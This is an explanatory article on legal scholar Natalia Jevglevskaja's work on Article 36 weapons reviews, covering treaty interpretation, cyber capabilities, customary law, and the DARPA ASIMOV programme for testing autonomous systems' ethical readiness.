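# Natalia Jevglevskaja and the legal review of new weapons

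## Career and the law of weapons review

Natalia Jevglevskaja is a legal scholar at the University of New South Wales (UNSW) in Sydney. Her best-known work concerns the legal review of weapons, a specialised part of the law of armed conflict, the rules that govern the conduct of war. In a weapons review, a state determines whether international law would forbid the use of a new weapon before its forces use it. Rain Liivoja and Sean Watts, the law professors who introduced the Lieber Institute's *AWS Legal Review Series*, described such reviews as once "the obscure province of military lawyers" and said that recent arguments over new military technology had drawn wider attention to them. Jevglevskaja's *International Law and Weapons Review* was published during those arguments, in 2021, and Cambridge University Press presents it as the first comprehensive analysis of the duty to conduct weapons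 reviews.

The duty to review new weapons comes from Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions for international armed conflicts. A state party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" must determine whether using it would, in some or all circumstances, breach the Protocol or any other rule of international law that binds that state. The duty therefore begins well before a weapon reaches the battlefield, and it covers states that buy weapons abroad as well as those that build them. Because states are bound by different rules, two states can review the same weapon and correctly reach opposite conclusions. For example, a party to the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions must reject a cluster bomb that a state outside that convention might keep. Article 36 does not specify who should conduct the review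 or how, so each state designs its own procedure.

Lawyers distinguish weapons law, which governs the weapon itself, from targeting law, which governs how it is used. A standard army rifle is lawful under weapons law because a soldier can aim it at a chosen person and it does not cause a forbidden kind of injury. An 1899 Hague declaration prohibits loading it with expanding bullets, whoever the target is. A soldier who fires the lawful rifle at a civilian breaks the targeting rule of distinction, under which attackers may aim only at fighters and military objectives, but the rifle remains a lawful weapon. Targeting law also includes proportionality, which forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage, and precautions, the duty to take feasible steps to spare civilians. Someone reviewing a rifle can largely leave targeting law to the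 soldier who fires it. That is much harder with a weapon that selects its own targets, a problem Jevglevskaja covers in a chapter of the book.

Many states appear not to conduct reviews. William Boothby, an honorary professor at the Australian National University who wrote the book's foreword, counted 174 parties to the Protocol and estimated that roughly one in ten had a known review system. He suggested that some parties may be ignoring the duty and that others may review weapons occasionally without a system. He also noted that the state with arguably the most experience of reviews is not a party, a description that fits the United States.

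### Education and posts

Jevglevskaja completed undergraduate studies in law at the University of Heidelberg in 2011 and a master's degree in law (LL.M.) at Utrecht in 2013. The master's was in public international law and was awarded cum laude, according to the notes for *The Obligation to Review New Weapons*, an episode of the podcast *Law and the Future of War* in which she was the guest. The earliest entry in UNSW's *Select Publications*, a 2013 article with O. Spijkers, is about sustainable development and fishing on the high seas rather than weapons.

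Before her doctorate, Jevglevskaja was a researcher and editor at the Max Planck Institute for Comparative Public Law and International Law in Heidelberg. She also worked as an in-house lawyer, advising private companies in Germany and Malta on contracts and employment. UNSW publishes no dates for these jobs, but in the book's acknowledgements she thanks Hans Wolfram Kessler for his understanding when she resigned and left Malta to begin a doctorate in Australia. The University of Melbourne awarded the degree in 2018.

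She next became a lecturer and research fellow at UNSW Canberra, which teaches at the Australian Defence Force Academy. She worked there on how international law applies to state cyber operations, and on the law, ethics and "value sensitive design" of military technology, meaning design that takes ethical values into account from the start. She then moved to UNSW's Faculty of Law and Justice in Sydney as a research fellow.

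The dates of both posts are uncertain because UNSW gives no start or end dates for them. Jevglevskaja's earliest publication with a Canberra colleague dates from 2019. She was already in Sydney according to the author's note in the book, and her first commentary on financial data, the subject of the Sydney post, came out in November 2021, so she had moved by 2021 at the latest. It is also unclear when her present honorary post replaced the research fellowship in Sydney.

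### How the specialism formed

Jevglevskaja's interest in weapons first appears in her 2014 review of *Weapons under International Human Rights Law*, a collection edited by Stuart Casey-Maslen, for the *Finnish Yearbook of International Law*. Her own book returns to human rights law and discusses whether the rights to life, to health and to freedom from torture belong in an Article 36 review.

Weapons review became the main subject in the Melbourne thesis, whose title begins *States' weapons review obligations under Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol* and ends "and beyond". The 2021 book, a revised version of the thesis, covers Article 36, customary international law (the unwritten law that binds states generally), and Article 82 of the Protocol, on legal advisers for military commanders.

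Jevglevskaja's acknowledgements describe how three supervisors contributed to her thesis. Tim McCormack helped lay the foundations and pointed her to sources. John Tobin, whose research includes children's rights, helped shape the framework and saw the project through to completion. Liivoja raised objections, and she thanks him for his incessant "I do not think so's". He later co-wrote with her on autonomous weapons. Boothby, who was not a supervisor, commented on the work in detail over several years, and she describes his input as extraordinary.

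She also interviewed or spoke with legal and defence officers in eleven countries, including Australia, Germany, Sweden and the United States, according to her acknowledgements. Another ten people, including the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix and the Egyptian jurist Georges Abi-Saab, gave her historical insight into the drafting of the treaty. States disclose little about their reviews and rarely open them to outsiders, so published documents alone would have given her a thin and probably flattering picture of what states do.

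The book credits two grants. The first, DP130100432, came from the Australian Research Council. It very probably funded *Emerging Technologies of Warfare as a Challenge to the Law of Armed Conflict*, which the University of Melbourne's *ARC Discovery Projects* lists under 2013 with A$316,000 in funding. The chief investigators, McCormack, Liivoja and Bob Mathews, set out to assess how the law copes with hostile uses of computer networks, robotics and nanotechnology, and to advise policymakers on improving it. The list does not give grant numbers, but two of the investigators supervised Jevglevskaja's thesis, and the book's acknowledgements also thank Mathews. The second grant, FA9550-18-1-0181, came from the US Air Force Office of Scientific Research. The book gives no project title for it, and its purpose remains unclear.

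### Work on other subjects

Several of Jevglevskaja's papers from around her time in Canberra deal with military technology but not with Article 36. Jai Galliott, a former Royal Australian Navy officer, co-wrote two of them. He led the Values in Defence & Security Technology Group at UNSW Canberra, according to the Modern War Institute. The University of Queensland (2019) announced that Galliott and Liivoja would jointly lead a five-year project on the legal and ethical limits of autonomous systems. The announcement names no other staff.

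*Customizable Ethics Settings for Building Resilience and Narrowing the Responsibility Gap* (2020), which Sadjad Soltanzadeh also co-wrote, is the more philosophical of Jevglevskaja's papers with Galliott. An ethics setting is a morally significant choice programmed into an autonomous machine in advance. If the setting is customisable, the user makes that choice instead of the manufacturer. The paper proposes such settings as a way to narrow the "responsibility gap", the worry that when an autonomous machine does harm, no human being can fairly answer for it. A user who has chosen the setting has at least made a decision that others can hold against them. The paper develops the idea through case studies in the engineering of autonomous systems.

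The other paper with Galliott, from 2019, is about airmen and drones, and its subtitle includes a warning against generalisation. In 2021 Jevglevskaja and Bianca Baggiarini wrote on how artificial intelligence might affect recruitment and retention in an all-volunteer military.

Jevglevskaja changed fields when she moved to Sydney, joining "The Financial Data Revolution", an Australian Research Council project on how data and technology are changing financial services. Much of the resulting work, most of it with Ross Buckley, deals with Australia's Consumer Data Right, which lets customers direct a company to pass on the data it holds about them. They also criticised screen scraping, in which a customer hands over a bank password so that another firm's software can log in and copy the account data, calling it "a lamentable practice" in the title of one paper. In 2024 Anton Didenko, Jevglevskaja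 and Buckley published *Customer Data Sharing Frameworks*, which draws twelve lessons for other countries on matters such as customer trust, enforcement and the participation of service providers.

Five of the twelve journal pieces in UNSW's selection are about data sharing, including every one from 2022 onwards. Only two deal directly with the weapons review obligation: a 2018 article on customary law and a 2019 article on the origins of Article 36. These two articles, the book, and a 2021 chapter co-written with Liivoja on humanitarian arguments in arms control make up a small body of work, most of which came from a single doctoral project.

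### Present roles and the ASIMOV programme

Jevglevskaja is now an Honorary Lecturer in the School of Private and Commercial Law at UNSW Sydney and a Director of the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security. Liivoja is also a Director, and is general editor of the institute's information portal on legal reviews, according to the University of Queensland's *Professor Rain Liivoja*. The institute aims to advance national and international law as a means to security, and weapons review is a visible part of its programme. In September 2025 the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security (2025) published the report of its third expert meeting on reviewing autonomous weapon systems, which can select and engage targets without further human action. It also now publishes the podcast on which Jevglevskaja was earlier a guest.

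In 2024–2025 she was a co-investigator on a contract under Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV), a programme run by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. The programme set out to measure numerically how ethically difficult a given military situation is and how ready an autonomous system is to act in it in line with "military operational values", the principles that guide military personnel during operations (DARPA 2024). It develops ways to test weapons and autonomous systems but does not build either. DARPA awarded seven contracts, six to companies such as Lockheed Martin and Kitware and one to UNSW. The programme's manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible".

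Deane-Peter Baker of UNSW Canberra leads the UNSW project, *Adversarial Generative Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The team includes computer scientists from Canberra, lawyers from Sydney and a group from Arizona State University (UNSW, 2025). Baker complained that international discussion of autonomous weapons had stayed at a general level, and he wanted a way to judge particular systems.

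Two papers have probably come out of the programme. Both acknowledge American defence funding without naming ASIMOV, and Jevglevskaja co-wrote neither. In *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025), Akay, Tolley and Abbass of UNSW Canberra examined how a computer should weigh ethical considerations against each other when it runs thousands of simulated situations with no human to consult. They compared two imaginary scenarios for an autonomous weapon. The first averaged 15 points for force protection and 4 for proportionality, and the second averaged 8 and 10. Two methods that derived the weights from the simulated data alone gave the considerations equal or nearly equal weight and favoured using the weapon in the first scenario. A third method, which also drew on an expert's prior judgement, gave proportionality 93% of the weight and reversed the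 ranking, scoring the second scenario 9.86 and the first 4.77.

Akay and colleagues read the reversal as evidence that human judgement matters, but it is also a reason for caution. Their third method gives a consideration more weight the further the simulation departs from what the expert expected, using the formula Σ *p* log(*p*/*q*), where *p* is each scenario's share of the variation in the simulated scores and *q* is the share the expert predicted. For proportionality, the simulation gave shares of 0.2 and 0.8, and the expert had predicted 0.1 and 0.9. That modest disagreement produced the 93%, so the figure reflects surprise rather than the importance of civilian lives. Akay and colleagues also assume that someone has already found acceptable ways to measure the ethical considerations, which is arguably the hardest part.

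The other paper, *REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026), comes from a team that includes Kitware staff. It breaks down five principles for military AI (that it be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable) into 135 things that a simulator can check. Each run produces a difficulty score and a record of which checks the system passed. The difficulty score reflects only the easiest of conditions such as rain, fog and altitude, so a drone flying in heavy fog but no rain gets no credit for the fog.

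They tried this in 215 configurations on a simulated four-rotor drone that had to find and report military assets such as a mobile radar. The drone recognised objects well and usually completed its mission, but it did badly at holding back from marking targets near civilian bystanders, even in the easy configurations. Diller and colleagues concluded that it should not operate where civilians are likely to be present.

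Their difficulty score can make a failure look like an improvement if it is read without the pass rate. In a worked example, when a system fails an easy check, its difficulty score rises from 30 to 50 because the failed check drops out of the calculation, while its pass rate falls from 100% to about 66%. Even so, the finding about bystanders is the sort of evidence a lawyer reviewing an autonomous weapon would want, because it concerns conduct that targeting law governs and that no inspection of the hardware would reveal.

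## What Article 36 requires, as Jevglevskaja reads it

Jevglevskaja's *International Law and Weapons Review* (paperback, April 2026) is largely a study of Article 36, a single 54-word sentence whose key terms the drafters of the Protocol did not define. She mainly argues that the article is broad enough to cover a wide range of new military technology and flexible enough for each state to organise reviews in its own way. She also argues that its limits depend on how states choose to interpret it.

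### The method

Articles 31 and 32 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties contain the standard rules for reading a treaty. An interpreter starts from the ordinary meaning of the words, in context and in light of the treaty's purpose, and uses the drafting records mainly to confirm the result or clear up an ambiguity. In *Interpretative Methodology* (2021), the book's third chapter, Jevglevskaja argues that these rules have shortcomings. She also complains that people who interpret the law of armed conflict usually present their conclusions without explaining how they reached them.

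Her remedy draws on Stanley Fish, an American literary theorist who argued that a text's meaning depends on the shared habits of a community of readers. On this view, an interpreter chooses one of several possible meanings and tries to persuade the community that it is the best. For Article 36, that community includes states, courts, non-governmental organisations, legal and military experts, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which prepared a draft of the Protocol in 1973.

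The book's contents pages show that, for most of the main terms, she starts with the Vienna rules, then looks at what states do, and then considers further suggestions and the drafting materials before proposing a meaning. Her interviews and conversations with officials in eleven states inform the part on what states do.

Those eleven states are all Western and all appear on Jevglevskaja's own list of states with a review process, so they are not a representative sample. One of them, the United States, is not a party to the Protocol. Under the Vienna rules, later practice counts as a guide to meaning when it establishes that the parties agree, and ten parties out of 174 cannot establish that by themselves. The interviews are better evidence of how conscientious states apply Article 36 than of what the parties as a whole think it means. This is less of a problem for Jevglevskaja under Fish's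 approach, because she has to show only that her reading is the most persuasive one.

### Where the provision came from

Jevglevskaja looked for an older duty that Article 36 might have restated, and whose history would help to explain it. In *Legal Review of New Weapons* (2021), the online version of her article on the provision's origins, she examined 13 earlier instruments on the use of weapons and found that none had a mechanism resembling Article 36. The Hague Conventions of 1899 and 1907, for instance, required states to give their armies instructions that matched the agreed rules, which a state could do without examining a weapon.

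Russell Buchan, a professor of international law at Reading, takes a different view from Jevglevskaja of the oldest of these instruments, the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which banned small explosive projectiles. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, Buchan (2026) treats the Declaration as an earlier source of the review obligation. Its wording favours Jevglevskaja. The closing paragraph mentions future scientific improvements in weapons, but in it the parties reserved only the option of reaching a further understanding with one another and did not undertake to check their own weapons.

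In the official records of the 1974–77 conference, Jevglevskaja found no unequivocal evidence of why states wanted Article 36, but she found enough to conclude that Germany and the United Kingdom were the key states behind it. Her sources also include a proposal that experts from Australia, Belgium, Canada, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States submitted to a preparatory conference in 1972.

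Jevglevskaja suggests that a set of West German military regulations, in force since 1961, "might well be" a predecessor of Article 36. The regulations required that weapons be developed in accordance with existing law. Like Article 36, they applied while a weapon was still in development, but an instruction to develop lawful weapons is not quite the same as a duty to determine whether a weapon is lawful.

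### What a state must review

In *Interpreting Article 36*, Jevglevskaja (2021) gives "weapon, means or method of warfare" a broad meaning. It covers military technology designed to damage objects or injure people and, in certain circumstances, technology that forces use for that purpose even though it was not designed for it. She points out that a device built to injure without killing is still a weapon, and that it may kill someone anyway. Methods of warfare are the ways in which forces use weapons, along with tactics and procedures that they adopt "on a structural basis". That would include a policy of bombing from high altitude but not one pilot's improvisation.

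States differ on what a review must cover. Buchan notes that the United States reviews weapons and weapon systems but not means and methods more generally. The Netherlands and Switzerland hold that a review of a missile must include a targeting sensor installed as part of it.

Software that helps people choose targets is harder to classify. Israel has used the Gospel system in Gaza to suggest buildings and other structures for attack, with human analysts vetting the suggestions. Buchan classes it as a means of warfare because it directly affects Israel's offensive capability, whereas software that only maps terrain would not count. Jevglevskaja's definition depends on damage and injury, and Gospel causes neither until someone acts on its advice. A lawyer using her definition could still require a review by taking the extra step of treating routine reliance on such software as a method of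 warfare.

Jevglevskaja reads "new" as covering state-of-the-art technology, anything newly introduced into a state's own arsenal, and existing weapons adapted in a way that changes their use or effects. A thirty-year-old tank is therefore new to the army that buys it second-hand. Buchan likewise says that a material change requires a fresh review. If a state modifies software that defends its own networks so that the software can pursue an intruder into enemy networks, the state must review it again. Making a drone lighter to save fuel does not require another review.

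Buchan would also require another review whenever a state's legal obligations change, for example when it joins a treaty. This is sensible policy, but it is hard to derive from the word "new" in Article 36, since the weapon is the same as before. Even without another review, a state that kept using a weapon it had just agreed to ban would be breaking the treaty.

### When the review starts and what it involves

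Article 36 applies during "study, development, acquisition or adoption". Jevglevskaja expects that when reviews begin in practice will depend on how states interpret the provision. Buchan gives a more specific timetable. The duty begins as soon as a state studies a weapon, including when it pays a university or company to do the research, although a review at that stage can be light. Technology studied for police use comes under Article 36 once the state identifies a military application. Development requires closer scrutiny, and a final check before the weapon enters service can be brief if the earlier reviews were thorough.

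A state that buys a weapon must also reach its own conclusion about whether the weapon is lawful. Jevglevskaja mentions estimates that many states may be relying on reviews by others. She holds that the obligation rests on each party, which counts against that practice, and Buchan, following the ICRC, rejects the practice outright. A seller may exaggerate a weapon's accuracy, and the buyer may plan to use it in ways the seller never considered.

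The verb "determine" in Article 36 requires a legal finding. In *Interpretation of Article 36* (2021), Jevglevskaja concludes that the law does not require a standing review body, so a small country that rarely buys weapons can convene reviewers when it needs them. But states that regularly develop or buy weapons need "a certain internal approach or coherent national measures". How much is enough to meet that standard is very much open to argument.

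In Buchan's account, the reviewer first confirms that Article 36 applies, then looks for a specific ban or restriction, such as the treaty ban on chemical weapons. If there is none, the reviewer turns to general rules, such as the prohibition on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering. The reviewer judges the weapon by its normal or expected use, so the possibility of misuse does not make it unlawful.

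The words "in some or all circumstances" allow a reviewer to approve a weapon for some uses but not others. Buchan gives the example of an incendiary weapon. In his view, the rule against unnecessary suffering forbids using it against people but not against an empty vehicle, so a reviewer can approve it on condition that forces use it only against objects with no one inside.

### Legal advisers and Article 82

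Article 82 of the Protocol requires states to make legal advisers available, when necessary, to military commanders. A state without a process for reviewing weapons might argue that its advisers already do that work, but Jevglevskaja mostly rejects this argument in *Weapons Reviews under the System of AP I* (2021). She accepts that an adviser can sometimes carry out a one-off review, but having advisers does not show that a state complies with Article 36. The officials who buy weapons need to know that the review requirement exists, and a lawyer attached to a field headquarters may first see a weapon years after the officials signed the contract.

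*Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a 2017 expert study of how international law applies to cyber operations, records support for a less formal process. Most of the manual's experts thought that advice from a legal adviser at the relevant level of command would suffice, according to CCDCOE's *Legal review of cyber weapons, means and methods of warfare*, a reference page from NATO's cyber defence centre. But the page reports this view when discussing duties common to all states, so it does not directly contradict Jevglevskaja's reading of what the treaty requires of its parties.

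Jevglevskaja thinks that cyber capabilities and autonomous weapons are likely to "entirely merge the boundaries" between Articles 36 and 82. Germany's official position, which CCDCOE reproduces, helps to explain why. A cyber tool usually exploits a weakness in one particular target, so a state often develops it while planning the operation. The lawyer reviewing the tool and the lawyer advising on the attack may then be considering the same facts at about the same time.

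### Whether human rights law belongs in a review

Jevglevskaja argues that Article 36 does not require reviewers to consider human rights law, although some scholars conclude that it does because it refers to "any other rule of international law". In her view, adding human rights is unlikely to improve on the protection that the law of armed conflict already offers, and so does not justify the extra analysis.

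*Isayeva v. Russia*, a case her book cites on the right to life, shows why this is plausible. The European Court of Human Rights found in 2005 that Russia had violated that right when its aircraft dropped heavy bombs on a Chechen village full of civilians. A lawyer applying the targeting rules on proportionality and precautions would very probably have condemned the attack too.

Buchan reads the text literally and would review a weapon against every rule that binds the state, including human rights and environmental law. He cites a chapter from the collection on weapons and human rights that Jevglevskaja reviewed in 2014. CCDCOE also uses all of international law as the standard. Dienelt's *The Shadowy Existence of the Weapons Review and Its Impact on Disarmament* describes the review as extending beyond both the law of armed conflict and disarmament law.

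Buchan's best example concerns privacy. An army might use artificial intelligence to watch everyone in a crowded city and pick out threats. The law of armed conflict permits armies to gather information, and careful targeting depends on it. A state bound by the European Convention on Human Rights may also have to satisfy the European Court's eight-part test for mass surveillance, but only if the right to privacy applies abroad and in wartime, which is unsettled. A reviewer who considers only the law of armed conflict would never ask whether it does. The rights that Jevglevskaja's chapter examines, such as the right to life, overlap with the law of armed conflict much more than the right to privacy does.

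Buchan has the stronger case on the wording, because Article 36 makes no exception for rules that overlap with others. His reading is also safer. A reviewer who includes human rights law wastes some time if Jevglevskaja is right about the overlap, but one who leaves it out may approve something unlawful if she is wrong.

Buchan's approach demands more expertise. He doubts that a commander and a legal adviser in the field could always apply it, and suggests that complex cases may need a team of specialists. He would have reviewers use the Martens Clause, a treaty provision that invokes "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience", to help interpret other rules, but not as a separate test.

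### Cyber operations that destroy data

According to Jevglevskaja, the most serious limit on Article 36 comes from the word "attack", which the article does not use. Article 49 of the Protocol defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence", and lawyers commonly define a weapon as something that can carry out an attack. In *Challenges to Article 36 Reviews Posed by (Autonomous) Cyber Capabilities* (2021), she warns that a cyber capability may do more harm than a traditional weapon and still escape review because its effects do not count as an "attack" in the conventional sense.

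A program could enter an enemy's servers in wartime and permanently erase the country's land registry without hurting anyone or damaging the machines. Millions of people might no longer be able to prove that they own their homes. But if violence means death, injury or physical damage, erasing the registry is not an attack. The program is then not a weapon, and the state that developed it can argue that no review was required.

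On a wider reading, destroying the data is itself a form of violence, so the program is a weapon and the state must review it. Buchan cites official papers from Austria, France, Germany, Japan and New Zealand to support the view that attacks can include "virtual harm", such as disabling a network or deleting data.

The definition matters beyond the review, because the rule of proportionality applies only to attacks. Under the narrow reading, the state could skip the review and, when it later ran the program, would not have to weigh the loss to civilians under that rule.

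An argument by the scholars Jeffrey Biller and Michael Schmitt, noted by CCDCOE, may avoid the problem. They argue that computer code is not a means of warfare but that cyber operations are a method of warfare. If so, a state would have to review the operation even though the program is not a weapon. This works only if a method of warfare need not involve an attack. States have also taken broader positions. Costa Rica, for example, would have states review ransomware they expect to use in armed conflict.

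Jevglevskaja does not claim that the law already covers the destruction of data. She argues that the law will change only if states see a need for it, and that without thorough reviews they may not notice the need. But the narrow reading exempts from review the programs that would reveal the gap, so a state would have to review them voluntarily to learn that such reviews should be mandatory. When she wrote, some governments even denied in UN talks that the law of armed conflict applied to cyberspace.

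### Reception

In his foreword, Boothby predicts that the book will become the "go-to" volume on Article 36 and says it belongs "on the desks, as opposed to on the shelves" of people who review weapons. He particularly values the word-by-word analysis and the attention to what states and practitioners do, because more states will set up reviews only if the duty makes practical sense to them.

Boothby knows the subject well, but his foreword is not an independent review because he commented on the research for years. Emily Crawford and Hitoshi Nasu formally examined the doctoral thesis behind the book as outside assessors and suggested improvements. Among later writers, Buchan quotes Jevglevskaja's 2018 article on customary law, and CCDCOE cites it as evidence that not everyone accepts a customary duty to review weapons.

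## Whether customary law requires weapons reviews

Article 36 binds only the parties to Additional Protocol I. Jevglevskaja lists 22 states outside it, including the United States, India, Israel, Pakistan, Iran, Türkiye, Indonesia and Singapore. The Asser Institute's *What is customary international law?* explains that custom applies to states that have not joined a treaty on the same subject. If custom includes a duty to review weapons, that duty therefore binds states such as the United States and India. Otherwise, they still may not use unlawful weapons, but under customary law they can decide for themselves whether to check in advance.

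Jevglevskaja concludes that customary international law does not require states to review new weapons. She made the argument in "Weapons Review Obligation under Customary International Law", a 2018 article in *International Law Studies*, and again in the sixth chapter of her 2021 book, a chapter with the same title as the article.

### The argument of the 2018 article

A customary rule needs both a general practice among states and *opinio juris*, the belief that the law requires the practice. Jevglevskaja requires the practice to be "extensive and virtually uniform", a phrase from a 1969 International Court of Justice judgment on how Germany, Denmark and the Netherlands should divide the North Sea seabed.

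She applies this test to the full Article 36 duty. For this duty to be customary law, states would have to review new weapons at the earliest stage of acquisition, and do so because they believed the law required it. A state that first reviews a missile a week before deploying it does not meet the first condition, and one that reviews weapons only as good management does not show *opinio juris*. Jevglevskaja finds too little evidence of either the practice or the belief.

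Some experts argue for a narrower customary duty to review a weapon before fielding it. This duty should be easier to prove, because late reviews would also count as practice. Jevglevskaja still finds too little practice, and too little sign that states feel bound, to establish even this duty.

The Protocol has 174 parties, which makes any customary duty harder to prove. A party that reviews its weapons may simply be obeying the treaty, so its conduct is weak evidence of custom. Lawyers call this the Baxter paradox. Buchan explains that courts have sometimes avoided it by treating very wide participation in a treaty as evidence of custom. He sees problems with doing that for Article 36 because most parties probably do not comply with it, and the states outside the treaty, whose conduct deserves particular weight, do not say that the law requires reviews.

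### How many states review weapons

In her book, Jevglevskaja counts at least twenty states that review new weapons. Nine of them had confirmed to the ICRC by 2006 that they had a review mechanism: Australia, Belgium, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. She added Austria, Canada, New Zealand and Switzerland after interviewing the responsible officials there. She included the other seven based on their statements at UN talks. In talks on unexploded munitions, Argentina, Denmark and Mexico said that they respected Article 36, and in talks on autonomous weapons, Finland, Israel, Italy and Russia described or asserted their compliance or practice.

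The evidence is much better for some of these states than for others. *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews* (Boulanin and Verbruggen 2017), written for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describes the procedures of nine states. Earlier legal literature covers Australia's procedure, and Denmark published its regulation in 2018. For five states, Jevglevskaja cites little more than those states' own statements.

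| Main evidence | Parties to the Protocol | Non-parties |
|---|---|---|
| Published account of the procedure | Australia, Belgium, Denmark, Germany, Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland, United Kingdom | United States |
| Confirmation to the ICRC, interviews or an official presentation | Austria, Canada, France | Israel |
| Statement that the state complies | Argentina, Finland, Italy, Mexico, Russia | None |

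Eighteen of the twenty states are parties, about a tenth of all parties. Counting only those with a published procedure reduces the share to about 6%. Some states may review weapons in secret, and Jevglevskaja's interviews identified four states that the ICRC had not listed. But nearly seventy more parties would have to be conducting reviews unnoticed to bring the share to even half. Secret reviews would also do little to create customary law, because other states cannot accept or reject a practice they don't know about.

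In the Lieber Institute's *Same but Different* (2024), Jevglevskaja later counted about 20 of the 174 parties, plus the United States, Israel and Türkiye. Türkiye is the only newcomer she names. Buchan, writing in 2026, still relies on a 2019 estimate of fewer than 20 countries.

On the 2024 numbers, about 11% of parties to the Protocol are known to review weapons, compared with three of the 22 non-parties in the book's list (14%). Three states are too few for a firm comparison, but joining the Protocol does not seem to have made a state much more likely to have a known review process.

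### The United States and Israel

The United States has reviewed weapons for longer than almost any other state. It and Sweden had formal procedures by 1974, three years before states adopted the Protocol, according to the ICRC's *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons, Means and Methods* (2006). Yet in a reply to SIPRI quoted in the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine Symposium* (2023), the U.S. Department of Defense called reviews a "best practice" and said that the United States "does not consider customary law to require these reviews as such".

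Buchan adds that the department's law of war manual describes weapons reviews as a matter of policy, and that the United States told UN talks on autonomous weapons that it does not regard Article 36 as customary law.

In 2016 Israel's delegate called reviews "the best instrument" for ensuring that a state uses only lawful means of warfare. In the same statement, the delegate noted that Article 36 does not bind Israel and, as Buchan observes, did not call reviews a customary obligation. Jevglevskaja cites India as an example of a state that has been sceptical or negative about Article 36 reviews generally.

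These positions are probably the strongest evidence for Jevglevskaja's view. Under the 1969 judgment, the practice behind a new customary rule should include that of states whose interests the rule specially affects. Large military powers outside the Protocol are obvious candidates, and the one with the most experience of reviews says it conducts them by choice.

### The case for a narrower duty

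Boothby disagrees with Jevglevskaja about customary law. In a passage from his textbook that CCDCOE quotes, he says that states outside the Protocol have an "implied obligation", which need not take the same form as Article 36. He finds evidence for it in "the practice of certain states before the adoption of AP1". The early American and Swedish procedures fit that description, and the West German regulations of 1961 may too.

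This shows that some states thought reviews worthwhile before any treaty required them, but not that they felt legally bound. The United States now says that it does not feel bound. Boothby's word "implied" suggests a better argument, that a ban on using indiscriminate weapons may itself create a duty to find out whether a weapon is indiscriminate, because a state has to know this to obey the ban.

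Two expert manuals, neither binding on states, also support some duty beyond the Protocol. The Harvard manual on air and missile warfare includes a review obligation narrower than Article 36, according to the Lieber Institute's post on Ukraine. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* says that all states must ensure that the cyber means of warfare they acquire or use comply with the law of armed conflict. It applies the wider duty, which begins when a state studies or develops a cyber capability, only to parties to the Protocol.

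The Tallinn position gives only limited support to a customary review duty. It requires a state to take some care over legality but leaves the method largely open, since most of the manual's experts would accept a legal adviser's advice instead of a formal review. Jevglevskaja examines both manuals in her chapter and rejects the narrower duty as well as the full one, because states have established neither through practice and *opinio juris*.

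### Common Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions

Another argument for a review duty rests on Common Article 1, the first article of all four 1949 Geneva Conventions, in which states undertake "to respect and to ensure respect" for the Conventions in all circumstances. The Conventions bind the United States, Israel and India, and Massingham (2016) notes in *The obligation to respect and to ensure respect in all circumstances* that every state has ratified them. In 2019 the ICRC said that the requirement to review new weapons also follows from this article.

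Buchan argues that because a state must guarantee that its armed forces respect the law of armed conflict, it must keep them from deploying a weapon whose use would always break that law, and impose limits on one whose use would sometimes break it. To do either, he argues, the state has to review the weapon before fielding it.

Buchan treats this duty as more limited than the one in Article 36. It begins later, just before a weapon enters service, and covers only the law of armed conflict, not every rule that binds the state. He quotes Jevglevskaja's 2018 article, in which she calls it "fallacious" to suggest that the two duties are identical.

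Buchan agrees with that remark and claims only the smaller duty, so it does not refute him. Jevglevskaja's evidence about practice does not settle the matter either. A new customary rule needs its own practice and *opinio juris*, but Buchan says that an existing obligation already requires reviews. To refute him, a critic has to show that a state can respect the law, and ensure respect for it, without reviewing its weapons.

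The wording of common Article 1 partly supports such a critic. It refers to respect for "the present Convention", and the 1949 Conventions mainly protect people such as the wounded, prisoners and civilians. Most rules on weapons are elsewhere. Buchan replies in effect that the obligation also exists in customary law, where it covers the whole law of armed conflict. This is reasonable, but it makes his argument depend on custom after all.

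The critic can also say that a duty to obey the law does not prescribe a procedure for obeying it. An army that buys an ordinary rifle already in service around the world may comply without a formal review. On this view, it makes sense for the United States to treat the rules on weapons as binding and reviews as a good way to follow them.

Buchan can answer that "ensure" demands active steps. *Common Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions and the Method of Treaty Interpretation* quotes the project lead for the ICRC's updated commentaries on the Conventions, who wrote that the application of the duty to ensure respect "has significantly expanded since the 1950s". But Massingham understands "ensure respect" as a duty on other states to use due diligence regarding violations by the parties to a conflict. She places a state's own good-faith compliance under "respect". If she is right, a state's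 review of its own weapons belongs mainly under "respect", and a broader reading of "ensure respect" does little to support Buchan's case.

Buchan's argument is most persuasive for complicated weapons. A state that fields a missile with an unfamiliar guidance system without asking anyone whether its forces can aim it at a lawful target is hardly making a good-faith effort to respect the law. The argument is less persuasive as support for a rule that every new weapon needs a legal review. Common Article 1 more plausibly requires reasonable care, and how much care depends on the weapon. The Tallinn majority's position, that a legal adviser's advice is enough, is close to this.

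### A non-party buys an armed drone

On Jevglevskaja's view of custom, India could buy an armed drone and its missiles from a foreign manufacturer and deploy them without a legal review. It would still have to obey weapons law and targeting law. If the missiles could not be aimed at a military objective, India would break the law by using them, but skipping the review would not be a separate breach of custom.

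Under the narrower duty that Boothby and the Harvard manual support, India would have to assess the drone before using it. Officials could wait until after the purchase, but they would risk owning an expensive aircraft that the air force could not lawfully fly in combat.

Buchan's reading of Common Article 1 would also require a review before the drone enters service, limited to the law of armed conflict. The reviewer might approve the missiles for use against isolated vehicles and forbid them in crowded streets, but would not consider whether the drone's cameras violate a right to privacy. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* would not cover the missiles. If India also bought software to break into enemy air defences, a commander could rely on a legal adviser's advice about it, according to the manual's majority.

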